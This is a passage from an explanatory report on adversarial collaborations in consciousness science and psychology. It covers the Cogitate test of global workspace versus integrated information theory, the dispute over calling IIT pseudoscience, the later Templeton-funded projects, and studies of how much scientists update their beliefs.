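His remaining objections concern what the experiment could measure. He argues that any physiologist would have expected lasting activity in the visual areas, because neurons there respond selectively even under general anaesthesia, and GNWT explains this activity as unconscious processing. He also argues that each electrode pools the signals of tens of thousands of neurons, too many to reveal a finely scattered prefrontal code. He therefore gives more weight to the positive prefrontal findings than to the null ones.

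### Did the theorists keep their commitment?

Kahneman had predicted that the theorists would break their signed promise to take unwelcome results seriously. They kept it in that nobody withdrew, both camps named the predictions that had failed, and both proposed ways to test their explanations. But neither camp wrote that it had become less confident in its theory. Kahneman and Treisman had behaved much the same way.

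Both statements also fit the one-way ratchet that Chis-Ciure warned about. IIT's supporters claim credit for a decoding test that could hardly have hurt their theory. Dehaene trusts the electrodes when they detect information in the prefrontal cortex and doubts them when they don't. His position is easier to defend than theirs, because a coarse instrument misses a real signal more often than it registers a false one. But he had approved these instruments for a test that both camps called critical for GNWT.

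A later preprint in defence of the theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, goes further than Dehaene did. It counts the first burst as a success within a predicted window of 200 to 800 milliseconds, three times as wide as the agreed one. It also argues that the experiment could not test GNWT's most central predictions, because these concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing and every picture was clearly visible. That is a real limitation, but Dehaene knew about it when he endorsed the design. Dehaene (2026) still presented ignition as a key prediction of the theory in a lecture at the Collège de France, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*. This is fair given the first burst, provided he also counts the absence of the second.

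The consortium points out that changing a theory's details after a failure usually weakens the theory, because the theorists derived those details from its own reasoning. By Lakatos's criterion, the explanations above deserve credit only if they lead to successful new predictions. Dehaene's explanation, for example, fails if people plainly notice his sliding object vanish and the second burst still doesn't appear. Both camps also look to experiments on animals, where researchers can record more densely and switch brain areas off. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out such a study. Its authors include Koch, Tononi and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop GNWT.

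### Did the experiment test the theories themselves?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, writing in Nautilus, observed that the predictions did not test either theory's core claims. He called this a pity but necessary for comparing the theories at all, since they start from different assumptions and try to explain different things. The predictions came closer to the core of GNWT than to that of IIT. Ignition is how a content enters GNWT's workspace, so a missing burst comes close to contradicting a core claim. IIT's supporters only conjecture that the back of the brain fits their mathematics best, so results there neither support nor undermine the mathematics.

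Another criticism is that other theories could have produced the same predictions, as the psychologist Joel Snyder told The New York Times. The consortium largely agrees, and says the successful predictions can't serve as evidence for IIT or GNWT in particular. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that such a test counts against a whole class of predictions rather than one theory. But a failed prediction still counts against the theory that made it, and IIT's failed prediction about synchronization was its most distinctive one.

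Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist who has his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the article for *Nature* and objected that the consortium had not carefully specified where in the brain it would test each prediction. He had a point, because in 2018 terms such as IIT's "posterior hot zone" had no exact boundaries. The consortium listed the regions in 2021, found the list too coarse, and asked the theorists for a finer one, which everyone approved only in June 2022. By then the laboratories had been collecting data for more than a year. The consortium replies that only preliminary results had circulated within the group, and that the theorists' final regions matched its own earlier list. This is a good answer for the MRI and MEG data, which the consortium had held back for the main tests, but not for the electrode data.

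The theories also had to meet different standards. Only GNWT depended on the decoding test, but IIT needed evidence of both lasting activity and lasting information, while GNWT needed evidence of only two bursts of activity. The consortium set this lower requirement because it expected information to be hard to detect when a picture disappeared. Each camp can therefore complain that part of the testing was easier for its rival. The rules did not obviously favour one theory overall, and both camps had accepted them before they knew the results.

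Some defenders of the project thought it unfair to belittle the predictions afterwards. Gomez-Marin (2023), in *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, accused IIT's critics of "charking", or changing the hypotheses after the results are known. The charge would be fair against a theorist who had signed the agreement, but outside critics had not signed it. They may judge a test irrelevant at any time, provided they would have said the same if IIT had failed it completely.

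### The letter calling IIT pseudoscience

The consortium announced its first results at a conference in New York in June 2023, almost two years before *Nature* published the article. Lau submitted his negative review in July and posted it online in August. On 15 September, a letter he had helped to write appeared with 124 signatories. According to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, the letter argued for labelling IIT "pseudoscience".

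The signatories, who called themselves "IIT-Concerned", said that the experiment had not tested the fundamental parts of IIT. They also objected to the theory's implications, such as that plants might be slightly conscious. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) explains that they feared taking IIT seriously would cause clinical and ethical harm in some cases. For example, using a wrong theory to judge whether an unresponsive patient is conscious could do serious damage. That risk is a reason to demand strong evidence, but a theory can be implausible or dangerous and still be scientific.

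Several people who had doubts about IIT still thought the letter went too far. Chalmers wrote that the theory has many problems, but that calling it "pseudoscience" was "like dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute", as ScienceAlert reports. He is an author of both the protocol and the *Nature* article, so he was not a neutral observer. Seth and Gomez-Marin also rejected the charge, though they criticized how IIT's supporters had defended the theory.

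Gomez-Marin's own reply to the letter was angrier. He argued that its real motive was hostility to any theory that departs from materialism, the view that everything is physical. He also warned that the damage would spread to the joint projects and the whole field, citing a Spanish science journalist who thought *Nature* had declared all consciousness research to be pseudoscience. The anecdote supports his warning, but his speculation about motives is irrelevant, because a hostile critic can still be right that a theory is untestable.

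The critics made that argument more carefully in March 2025. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025) argues that IIT is unscientific because its core claims cannot be tested even in principle. Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact", and that the new article only added a philosophical veneer.

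On Lakatos's account, IIT can have an untested core, as GNWT and Newton's physics do, as long as that core keeps leading scientists to successful new predictions. The critics can reply that IIT's predictions about the brain do not really follow from its core, and that its supporters could have placed consciousness elsewhere without changing the mathematics. IIT's supporters answer that their mathematics favours the dense grids of neurons at the back of the brain. They could strengthen this answer by calculating a result that other theories do not predict, for a system small enough to measure.

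### What part did the first announcement play?

Journalists reported the results before *Nature*'s reviewers had judged them. The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works* says that *Science*, *Nature*, The New York Times and The Economist all covered the announcement, and that this publicity apparently prompted the letter. Daily Nous also describes the letter as a response to publicity about IIT.

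The announcement therefore probably explains when the letter appeared and why it was addressed to the public, but the letter's objections drew on criticisms that scientists had been making of IIT for years. Lau would presumably have criticized the brain regions in his review even without a public event. But presenting results on stage at a conference encourages the audience to look for a winner, and researchers who consider a theory unscientific will object when it is presented there as one of two leading contenders. The consortium could have waited for peer review, but that would have kept a large result of public interest from other scientists for almost two years.

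The letter also turned attention to a less useful question, whether IIT counts as science, which no result from the project could have decided. The theorists had been arguing over the experiment's missing bursts of brain activity and scarce electrodes, a dispute that new data can resolve.

### The lost bet and the outside audience

At the same New York conference, Koch conceded a bet to Chalmers. In 1998 Chalmers had wagered a crate of wine that scientists would not find the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch handed him a bottle of Madeira on stage.

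Koch conceded the bet because scientists had no clear answer, not because IIT had been refuted. He might have won if the evidence had decisively favored either IIT or GNWT. Two years later he signed the statement that the results corroborate IIT's overall claim. The bet shows that a concession is easier to obtain when the two sides have fixed a date and a stake, as Koch and Chalmers had. The theorists in the experiment had only promised to take the results seriously.

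Seth told The New York Times that changing other people's minds was the best one could hope for, much as Kahneman had argued. But Lau wrote to the newspaper that he did not get the impression from recent discussions that the challenges had "done anything to the theories". Comments from a few prominent researchers, some of whom had already taken sides over the letter, are weak evidence about a whole field. It would be better to ask many uninvolved researchers how confident they are in each theory before the results and again afterwards.

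The philosopher Tim Bayne, writing in PsyPost, thinks it useful for individual scientists to hold on to their theories, provided that the research community can correct itself. He values the project for that reason. A 2022 analysis had shown that a study's design alone was enough to predict which theory of consciousness it would support, and rivals who design a study together can counteract this bias. But outsiders can correct a theory only if they know which predictions failed, and Bayne wrongly reports that the researchers found no ignition when a picture first appeared. They did find it, and Dehaene's defence largely rests on that burst.

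## What have the other joint tests of consciousness theories found?

The other joint tests have found very little so far. As of December 2026, the first Cogitate experiment appears to be the only completed test of rival theories' main predictions among the five projects in its programme. The other four projects have produced protocols, some behavioural findings and a first analysis of brain recordings.

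### A programme to reduce the number of theories

The Templeton World Charity Foundation hopes to make progress by reducing the number of theories, according to its *Accelerating Research on Consciousness*. Dawid Potgieter, who designed the programme, planned several collaborations over five years. He did not expect them to produce a single theory that explains everything, according to Quanta Magazine's *Neuroscience Readies for a Showdown Over Consciousness Ideas* (2019). The foundation originally committed $20 million and now puts the whole initiative at $30 million.

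Theorists met at six workshops to look for experiments, and five of them led to a funded project. The exception, at the University of Arizona in January 2020, set IIT against the theory of Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff that consciousness depends on quantum processes inside neurons. Penrose, Hameroff, Tononi and Koch all took part, but the group could not find a suitable experiment. Hakwan Lau, who later helped write the letter against IIT, attended the workshop that led to the first project. Participants there also discussed higher-order theories, but the experiment did not test those theories.

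| Project | Theories | Grant period | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogitate | GNWT and IIT, in people | Funded in May 2019 | First experiment published; partial analysis of the second |
| Animal models | GNWT and IIT, in mice and macaques | December 2021 to September 2026 | Protocol published; no results |
| First-order and higher-order theories | Recurrent processing theory and two higher-order theories | December 2020 to December 2023 | Early behavioural results; no published verdict from brain imaging |
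| INTREPID | IIT, neurorepresentationalism and active inference | March 2022 to February 2025 | Protocols published; no results from the main experiments |
| ETHOS | Several higher-order theories | December 2023 to September 2028 | No results |

Three of these grants ran out before the projects had published their main results.

### The second Cogitate experiment

For its second experiment, the Cogitate Consortium needed pictures that people would sometimes miss, so participants played an absorbing video game while faces and objects appeared in the background. The pictures were easy to see and stayed on the screen for a relatively long time, but players concentrating on the game sometimes missed them. The pictures were just as clear when people missed them as when they noticed them, unlike in experiments that make pictures faint.

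The consortium preregistered separate plans for functional MRI and MEG, according to Ferrante and colleagues, but does not appear to have published a verdict on either theory. *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes an analysis of MEG and EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp). In a third of the trials, the game paused half a second after the picture appeared, and participants said whether they had seen one. The researchers used the brain activity in these trials to train a program to distinguish seen from unseen pictures. They then used the program to sort the EEG recordings from the other two thirds, in which participants were not asked whether they had seen a picture.

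The researchers identified two stages of processing, but this does not by itself decide between the theories. A supporter of GNWT could identify the later stage with ignition, while a supporter of IIT could say that the experience belongs to the earlier stage and the later one only follows from it. The method also has two possible weaknesses. If players could not tell which trials would end in a question, they may have prepared an answer every time. And if a program sorts trials by their brain activity, the trials it labels as seen will tend to show that same activity when tested, unless the researchers use different parts of the signal for sorting and testing.

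### GNWT and IIT in animals

The animal project uses Neuropixels, probes that record hundreds of individual neurons, and optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Global Workspace vs. Integrated Information* (2025), macaques spend six to twelve months learning to match faces or objects. The monkeys then see targets that require a response, faces that do not, and irrelevant pictures, so the researchers can separate seeing from acting. Mice learn to respond to sounds and ignore sights, or the reverse.

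The theories make much the same predictions as in the human experiment, but the foundation says IIT makes no claim about the role of the frontal lobe. If so, finding information there would support GNWT without counting against IIT.

In February 2025 the project's leader, Yuri Saalmann, said the experiments would begin once a journal had approved the plan. The researchers expected the experiments to take about two years. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published the protocol in 2026, so results may not be available for some time.

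### INTREPID and active inference

INTREPID tests IIT against two theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. Cyriel Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism holds that experience is the brain's best estimate of the world, built from several senses, and that experience requires active neurons but not movement or attention. In Karl Friston's active inference account, experience changes only through movement or attention.

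Robinson and colleagues published the protocol for their study of active inference in December 2025, while they were still collecting data. No results seem to have appeared since. The study's two experiments use the vanishing-target illusion described earlier.

The target is a grey photograph of a face, nine degrees away from a dot in the centre of the screen. Participants stare at the dot and press a button when they can no longer see the face. Up to a second later, the dot changes colour. In active trials, participants then look at where the face was. In passive trials, the whole display moves instead, replaying an eye movement recorded earlier. In both kinds of trial, participants press a button as soon as they see the face again.

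In another version, the computer removes the face when the person's gaze comes within an invisible circle around it. The circle grows after each trial in which the person saw the face return and shrinks after each trial in which they didn't, until they see the face about half the time. If active inference is right, the circle should end up larger when people move their own eyes. Afterwards, they try to recognize the face and rate their confidence.

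The researchers plan to stop at 55 usable participants, tested in Melbourne and in Jena, Germany. They write that finding no difference between active and passive trials would be strong evidence against active inference. That seems too confident. By a rough calculation, the sample has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations, but about a 70% chance of missing a difference half that size. The researchers also plan to discard any trial in which the face takes more than a second to return after the dot changes colour. Active inference predicts slow returns in passive trials, so this rule could hide part of the effect.

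A positive result could also be disputed. Moving the eyes may make people more alert, so the researchers record heartbeat and pupil size and will adjust for them if they differ between the two conditions. But alertness is part of the process that active inference describes, whereas in the other two theories it is a separate influence. If the difference between conditions disappeared after the adjustment, Friston's supporters could say that the analysis had removed what they were testing, and their rivals could say that ordinary alertness explained the result.

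### How confident was each theory?

The table gives the theorists' main preregistered predictions for each INTREPID experiment, with their confidence in brackets.

| Experiment | IIT | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing inactive neurons in mice | Perception changes (high) | No change (high) | No change (medium) |
| Judging space across the blind spot | Space is distorted (medium) | Distortion or no change (high) | No change (medium) |
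| Looking for a vanished face | Earlier return in active trials, or no difference (low) | Earlier return in active trials, or no difference (medium) | Earlier return in active trials (high) |

Jakob Hohwy, whose laboratory at Monash University runs the study of active inference, says in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025) that every theory has "a lot of skin in the game". The table supports this only for the mouse experiment, where either likely outcome would contradict at least one theory's confident prediction. Active inference makes a clearly risky prediction in all three experiments, IIT in two and neurorepresentationalism in one. A confident prediction of "distortion or no change" carries little risk, because nearly any result would fit it.

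The mouse experiment is also the best test of IIT's distinctive claims. According to IIT, a neuron that stays silent still contributes to experience if it could have fired. Researchers use light to prevent such neurons from firing. Brain activity should stay the same, so the other two theories predict no effect. IIT predicts that the mouse's perception will change, because the structure of possible causes and effects has changed. It is hard to silence only neurons that were already inactive, and to tell from a mouse's behaviour whether its experience has changed.

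Robinson and colleagues say only that a Bayesian analysis weighting each result by these confidence ratings "may be performed". The published ratings are words rather than numbers, so whoever runs the analysis will have to decide, preferably before seeing the results, how much more a "high" confidence prediction should count than a "medium" one.

Meanwhile the rivals have compared their theories in a joint review, *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025). The project's researchers have also published a study of the brain activity involved in reporting an experience, described in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Adversarial collaboration to test contrasting predictions from Integrated Information Theory*. The study found that frontal areas start this activity and that the parietal cortex, further back, determines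 whether it reaches the visual areas again. Current theories do not explain these separate roles, so the finding does not favour one theory over another.

### Higher-order theories

In first-order theories, activity in the sensory areas is enough for conscious perception. One of these is recurrent processing theory, in which signals passing back and forth between sensory areas produce awareness. In higher-order theories, another part of the brain, probably in the prefrontal cortex, must also represent the sensory activity. A project led by Biyu Jade He tests recurrent processing theory against two higher-order theories, one from Lau and one from the philosopher Richard Brown.

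One of its experiments concerns the edges of the visual field. People seem to see more colour there than their visual system should be able to supply, and supporters of higher-order theories attribute the excess to higher brain areas. They would lose one of their arguments if the experiment found no excess, while finding one would challenge first-order theories. In Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2025), the philosopher Ned Block, who helps to lead the project, says that the experiments do show an excess. The project's director more cautiously describes the behavioural results as "weakly supporting" higher-order theory. Her caution seems right, because the visual cortex might itself fill in the missing colour. She expects the most conclusive evidence to come from brain imaging, which she hoped to finish in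 2025, but no theory-testing result from it appears to have been published.

The project's other experiment uses pictures that change so slowly that people fail to notice. It tests whether conscious experience can vary independently of prefrontal activity. Evidence that it can would count against higher-order theories. Failure to find such evidence would count against first-order theories, but less strongly, because the experiment may not have been sensitive enough.

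Templeton World Charity Foundation's *An Adversarial Collaboration to Test Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories* summarizes three behavioural studies of these slow changes. People who kept missing the change had a detailed but quickly fading memory of the most recent image, and a lasting memory too vague to reveal the change. Storing a detail does not prove that a person was conscious of it, though a first-order theorist could take the detailed memory as a sign that people had seen more than they noticed. According to He, the findings did not test the theories conclusively.

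ETHOS, which has a $3.46 million grant, tests higher-order theories against each other. The theories differ on how much the higher-order representation contains. When someone sees an apple, the representation may copy the red colour and round shape, or only mark the signal from the visual areas as reliable. The theories also differ on whether the representation can be wrong, so that a person experiences green while the visual areas register red.

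Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How ETHOS* (2025) describes three planned experiments. One will use visual adaptation to measure how detailed the higher-order representation is, and another will use brain imaging to compare perception with imagination. In the third, hypnotized people will receive a suggestion that a red apple is green. The experiment would support theories that allow such errors if the higher-order representation changed while the visual areas still registered red. The researchers would also need evidence that participants really saw green rather than just saying so to comply. They have not reported results from any of the three experiments.

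### Do the later designs answer the complaints?

The first Cogitate experiment is the only one so far in which a theory failed a prediction that its supporters had called critical. The later projects address several objections to that experiment. The video game makes people miss some pictures, probes in animals can pick up the fine detail that Dehaene said the electrodes would blur, and switching off brain areas can test whether those areas are necessary for consciousness. INTREPID's mouse experiment comes closer to testing the core of IIT than decoding pictures did.

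The projects have done less to keep theorists away from the data. In ETHOS, the two leaders contribute theories of their own but will not run the experiments, whereas some of INTREPID's theorists help run theirs. The University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID* lists Pennartz's research group as the site of the mouse experiment and Boly, a proponent of IIT, as the leader of one part of the blind-spot work. Hohwy, who helped to develop the active inference account, leads the test of that theory. An outside laboratory is due to repeat each experiment, and a separate committee will check the analyses. If the original and the repeat disagree, the outside laboratory's result deserves more weight, provided it tested enough people.

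## How often do the rivals change their minds?

Kahneman expected even successful joint studies to change few minds, but he was judging mainly from his own projects. In spring 2022, Isch and colleagues searched for joint studies that reported new data. They found 18 projects and contacted all 87 people who had worked on them. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects answered, most in a written survey and the rest in interviews. Three had been arbiters, and most of the others had been rivals.

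### What the participants reported

One question was whether "either of you" had changed their beliefs by the end, and why. Isch and colleagues sorted the answers into three groups. About 34% of respondents reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave an answer the researchers classed as complicated. These shares match 10, 7 and 12 people out of 29, so they seem to include the arbiters, who had no theory of their own at stake.

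The wording makes the 34% hard to interpret, because people could truthfully say yes if only their opponent had moved. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had shifted about equally or that the opponent had come closer to them. But some of the complicated answers describe real changes. One respondent said that each theory had "evolved a bit", and another had learned when each side's intuition holds. A third objected to the question, arguing that science is about theory and evidence and that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant.

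The changes people described were mostly narrow. One team found that its sharp disagreement with the existing model came partly from a decision in its own analysis. That is a useful correction, but much less than giving up a theory. Many participants also became more sceptical about behavioural science in general. One became more convinced that researchers often design experiments in ways that help support an argument.

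No respondent said that the results favoured the opponent, and five complained that the opponent had moved too little. A result that favours one side goes against the other, so a balanced group of candid participants should include some who say they lost. Either the losers didn't answer the survey or they didn't think they had lost. Kahneman's 15 extra IQ points would explain the second possibility, but we can't tell from the survey which is true.

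Participants were more positive about the experience itself. Most found the joint study harder than their other projects, mainly because they had to argue over definitions and methods before they could start. But they most often reported no personal conflict, and most of the conflicts they did report were minor. A majority rated the joint study above their other work, and nobody rated it lower. Twenty-seven of the 29 would do it again, though nine of them only under particular conditions, such as the right opponent. One person would not, and one had retired and did not answer.

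These figures probably make the method look more successful than it is. Isch and colleagues contacted the members of one project that had failed to produce a joint article, but nobody from an abandoned project replied. People who felt vindicated may also have been more willing to answer. Respondents had to recall what they had believed before the study, and some projects on the list were decades old. Clark and Tetlock, two of the survey's three authors, campaign for the method and had taken part in one of the listed projects.

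The survey also lacks a comparison group of scientists who argued in the usual way, through critiques and replies, so it can't show whether 34% is high or low. That figure may be high, since Rohrer et al. observe that researchers seldom publicly question their own earlier conclusions and that science usually relies on other people to find the errors.

### What each side has said in public

The table covers the completed projects in psychology and consciousness science described so far. "D" marks a position documented in a statement by the rivals, and "I" marks one inferred from how they interpreted the results. A dash means no statement by that side is known.

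| Dispute | Outcome | First side | Second side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in a visual effect | Each rival's test went against the other's theory | Kahneman: no change (D) | Treisman: no change (D, but only in Kahneman's account) |
| Who should set goals | Curt instructions explained most of the conflict | Latham: accepts that the way a goal is assigned matters (I) | Erez: accepts that assigned goals can work if explained (I) |
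| Regret | Regret about inaction can be wistful or close to despair | Kahneman: accepts that it can be intense (D) | Gilovich and Medvec: accept that much of it is wistful (I) |
| Duration of experiences | Joint comment, no experiment | Kahneman: probably changed more than he thought (D) | Ariely and Loewenstein: shifted their position (D) |
| The Linda problem | Both made failed predictions | Kahneman: representativeness can be overridden (D) | Hertwig: ambiguity is only one cause (D) |
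| Loss aversion in buying | Somewhat favoured the economists | Kahneman: – | British economists: no reason to change (I) |
| Expert intuition | Agreed conditions for trusting it | Kahneman: kept his basic view (D) | Klein: kept his basic view (D) |
| Sensing a stare | Two positive results for one experimenter, then none | Schlitz: allows that chance or flaws may explain them (I) | Wiseman: allows that something may have disrupted a real effect (I) |
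| Precognition | No better than chance | Proponents: – | Sceptics: no reason to change (I) |
| Eye movements and memory | No benefit | Proponents: still defend the older findings (D) | Sceptics: no reason to change (I) |
| Posed smiles | Two methods worked, the pen was inconclusive | Proponents: – | Sceptics: – |
| Bias in hiring scientists | Bias against men, the reverse of the original finding | Those who doubted the original: – | Those who thought it likelier to hold up: – |
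| Students and free speech | One of two figures passed the agreed benchmark | Original researchers: – | Critics: – |
| Income and happiness | Average happiness keeps rising, a plateau among the unhappy is doubtful | Kahneman: had mislabelled what he measured (D) | Killingsworth: had wrongly assumed one pattern for everyone (D) |
| Working memory | No theory predicted all the results | Logie's team: revised details, kept the core (D) | The other two teams: the same (D) |
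| Consciousness | Both theories failed an important prediction | IIT: admits one failure, states no loss of confidence (D) | GNWT: the same (D) |

All sides documented some change in their views in four of the 16 projects: those on duration, the Linda problem, income and working memory. None of the four had a clear winner, so each side could give something up without conceding the whole argument. In the income project, Killingsworth and colleagues admit mistakes unusually directly, although they also blame standard practices in social science for them.

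The projects on precognition, eye movements and hiring had much more one-sided results, but the side that did worse is not known to have conceded anything in any of them. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and people may have changed their minds without saying so. Still, rivals seem to concede more easily when their opponents do too.

Kahneman took part in seven of the 16 projects, including three of the four with documented changes of mind on all sides. He was unusually willing to write about his mistakes, so the table may make concessions look more common than they would be among other scientists.

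### How much should they have changed?

An arbiter who had worked on several projects told Isch and colleagues that nobody had entirely changed their mind, "but the results so far have not warranted that". The arbiter said both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. If so, small changes may have been the right response to mixed evidence.

Some participants said that both sides had moved towards the middle. If only two theories are possible, and the rivals agree on how probable each makes the result, Bayes' rule doesn't allow this, because both people must move towards the same theory. Both can move to the middle if there is a third possibility, such as each theory being right in some circumstances. Suppose each rival gives their own theory 70%, the opponent's 10% and this compromise 20%. They then get a mixed result that is 80% likely under the compromise but only 20% likely under either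 theory. Both rivals should now give the compromise 50% and their own theory about 44%. Both have learned a good deal without being won over by the other, which a survey would miss if it measured only whether people abandoned their theory.

Calculating how much rivals in a real project should change their minds requires knowing how confident they were in their views beforehand and how likely they thought each result was. Rivals rarely record either number. Research on replication studies comes closer to providing them.

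### Psychologists and failed replications

For *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021), psychologists read summaries of published findings that large groups of laboratories were about to test again. For each finding, they estimated the true size of the effect and how likely it was to be more than trivial, defined as at least a tenth of the typical difference between people. A year or more later, they read the replication results and answered again. The analysis covers 1,096 people.

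McDiarmid then calculated what each person should have believed. He turned their first answers into a bell curve of possible effect sizes and combined it with the replication result, giving more weight to whichever was more precise. The table shows the average probability that an effect was more than trivial. The last two columns convert the averages into odds, as a rough guide to how strong people took the evidence to be and how strong it was under the model.

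| The replication should have made people | Before | After | After, according to the model | Strength people gave the evidence | Strength in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident | 63% | 28% | 5% | About 4 to 1 | About 30 to 1 |
| More confident | 68% | 80% | 97% | About 2 to 1 | About 18 to 1 |

Psychologists changed their minds substantially and in the right direction, but they treated strong evidence as if it were much weaker. They were too cautious about evidence for published findings as well as evidence against them, which is hard to explain as simple loyalty to those findings.

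The model assumes that people fully trust the replication as a test of the original effect. Someone who suspects that it tested something slightly different should change their confidence less than the model implies. When people should have lost confidence, theirs fell on average by about 60% of the amount the model implied. That would be the right amount for someone who, after seeing the result, thought the replication had a 60% chance of being a fair test and that an unfair test would be uninformative.

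McDiarmid checked this by looking only at cases where people had rated the replication high in quality and very similar to the original. They still moved only to 17% where the model gave 4%, and to 83% where it gave 98%. Doubts about the replications seem to explain some of the caution, but not all of it. The rating scales had only three steps, though, so even people who gave the top rating may have had some doubt. McDiarmid also had to assume the shape of people's beliefs. He estimated that their final answers would be about right only if they had started out almost three times as certain as the model assumed.

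He found little sign that people were protecting their beliefs. They changed their estimates at least as much as they had predicted they would, and there was at most trivial evidence that believers judged a replication's methods more harshly after seeing an unwelcome result. People who described themselves as open to being wrong changed their estimates slightly more, but those who claimed expertise in biased reasoning did not.

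This is more hopeful than Kahneman's view, but the participants may have guessed that the study was about changing one's mind and tried to look open-minded. They were also mostly judging other people's work. A replication with thousands of subjects gives a fairly clear answer about one effect, whereas rivals in a joint study often get a mixed answer about a theory they have defended for years.

### Do onlookers move more than rivals?

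Kahneman thought that everyone except perhaps the theorist eventually sees when a theory is in decline. He offered a reason in his own case. When he looked for positions he would never give up, he found preferences for certain methods and tastes in theories, such as a dislike of reducing thought to flow charts. To his surprise, these tastes had been explicit before graduate school. An experiment can hardly change a taste, and Kahneman concluded that he and his critics often argued from differences that no evidence could resolve. But onlookers have tastes too, so on this account the people most likely to change their minds are those who haven't yet formed such tastes.

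McDiarmid had asked people how much they wanted each finding to hold up. When a replication was discouraging, those who most wanted the finding to survive lost more confidence than others, mainly because they had started out more confident. Among people who had started equally confident, each step up the five-point scale of personal investment was associated with a final estimate only about two points higher. Wanting a finding to be true after reading a summary is very different from having built a career on it, so the result is weak evidence about someone like Dehaene or Tononi.

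Onlookers have weaknesses of their own. van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023), in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, gave researchers descriptions of four experiments that all tested one theory. Belief in the theory rose with the number of significant results, as it should, but many people underestimated the evidence when some experiments succeeded and others failed. (The abstract originally said "overestimate", which van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2025) reversed in a *Correction*.)

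Two successes in four experiments can be evidence that an effect is real, even though they look like a draw. If each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, that result is about 11 times as likely when the effect is real as when it isn't. Joint studies tend to produce mixed results like this, so onlookers may learn less from them than they should.

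Belief in the theory also didn't depend on whether the researchers had preregistered the replications, although people believed in it less when they assumed that someone had manipulated the analysis. If preregistration doesn't make readers trust a result more, the other safeguards of a joint study may not either.

No one has directly compared how much rivals and onlookers changed their minds after the same joint study. The consciousness experiment would have been a good opportunity to do so. Ferrante and colleagues write that one of its aims was to give theorists the means to change their minds, but they do not report measuring what the theorists or outside researchers believed before and after it.

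### How to measure both

Protzko and Simons, in *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, describe a design that joint studies could borrow. They asked scientists collecting data for six large replication projects how strongly they believed in the original effect and how big they thought it was. The scientists answered before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's results, and again after seeing everyone's. Comparing their answers can show whether people give too much weight to data they collected themselves.

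In a joint study, the arbiter could privately ask each rival how likely they think each theory is to be true, including a compromise, how likely each possible result is, and how likely the test is to be valid. Their answers would determine, before anyone saw the data, how much each rival should change their mind. The arbiter would ask again when the results came in, and once more a year later, when the rivals had had time to find new explanations. Since each project has only a few rivals, researchers would have to combine many projects to estimate how much rivals usually change their minds.

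Onlookers are easier to study because there are more of them. The arbiter could recruit researchers from the same field who had no part in the project and ask them the same questions at the same times. Some should answer only after the results, in case being asked beforehand affects their answers. The others could be randomly assigned to read the results with or without the rivals' commentaries, which would show whether people change their minds less after reading a theorist's defence. If answers vary about as much as they did in McDiarmid's study, roughly 100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference.

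## Can journals and funders make the practice normal in social science?

Such measurements require combining many projects, which is impossible while joint studies are rare. Since 2021 Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, have led a campaign to make joint studies routine. They argue that psychology's recent reforms do not address its most stubborn disputes, and that journals and funders will have to push researchers to work with their rivals because they are often reluctant to volunteer.

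### Why preregistration is not enough

Open science rules leave researchers free to choose convenient definitions, as in the example of the reminder letters. Clark, Tetlock and two colleagues base much of their case in *Keep your enemies close* on this weakness. For instance, a psychologist who believes conservatives are rigid thinkers could define rigidity as a liking for order, while a sceptic could define it as a failure to change one's mind when the evidence changes. Each might well get the result they expected, and neither would have to explain the other's result.

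Choices in the analysis cause the same trouble. Isch and colleagues mention research on "nudges", small changes to the way people see their options. One group found that nudges had a small to medium effect, while another made different assumptions about the same data and found no effect.

A single team can also address this problem by repeating its analysis under many definitions and reporting how often the result holds. But a like-minded team may never think of the definition that would undermine its result, while a rival will insist on including it.

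Kahneman suggested in 2003 that editors could require critics and the authors they criticize to make a good-faith effort to explore their differences constructively. Clark quoted this suggestion in 2024, when she, Stephen Ceci, Lee Jussim and Wendy Williams published an article calling for more joint studies. According to Clark, the article lists 60 debates that would benefit from them. The 2022 article had gone further by proposing to build the method into peer review.

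Neither proposal covers what an editor should do if one side stalls. The editor could ask both sides whether they expect different results from some affordable study. If they do, the editor could offer to review a joint plan as a registered report. If they don't, or if they haven't agreed on a plan within, say, three months, the editor would print the critique and a reply as usual. Without a deadline, an author could hold up a correction for years just by agreeing to talk. Some critiques also need no new data, as in Jussim's example of Stalin the conservative.

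### The project at Pennsylvania

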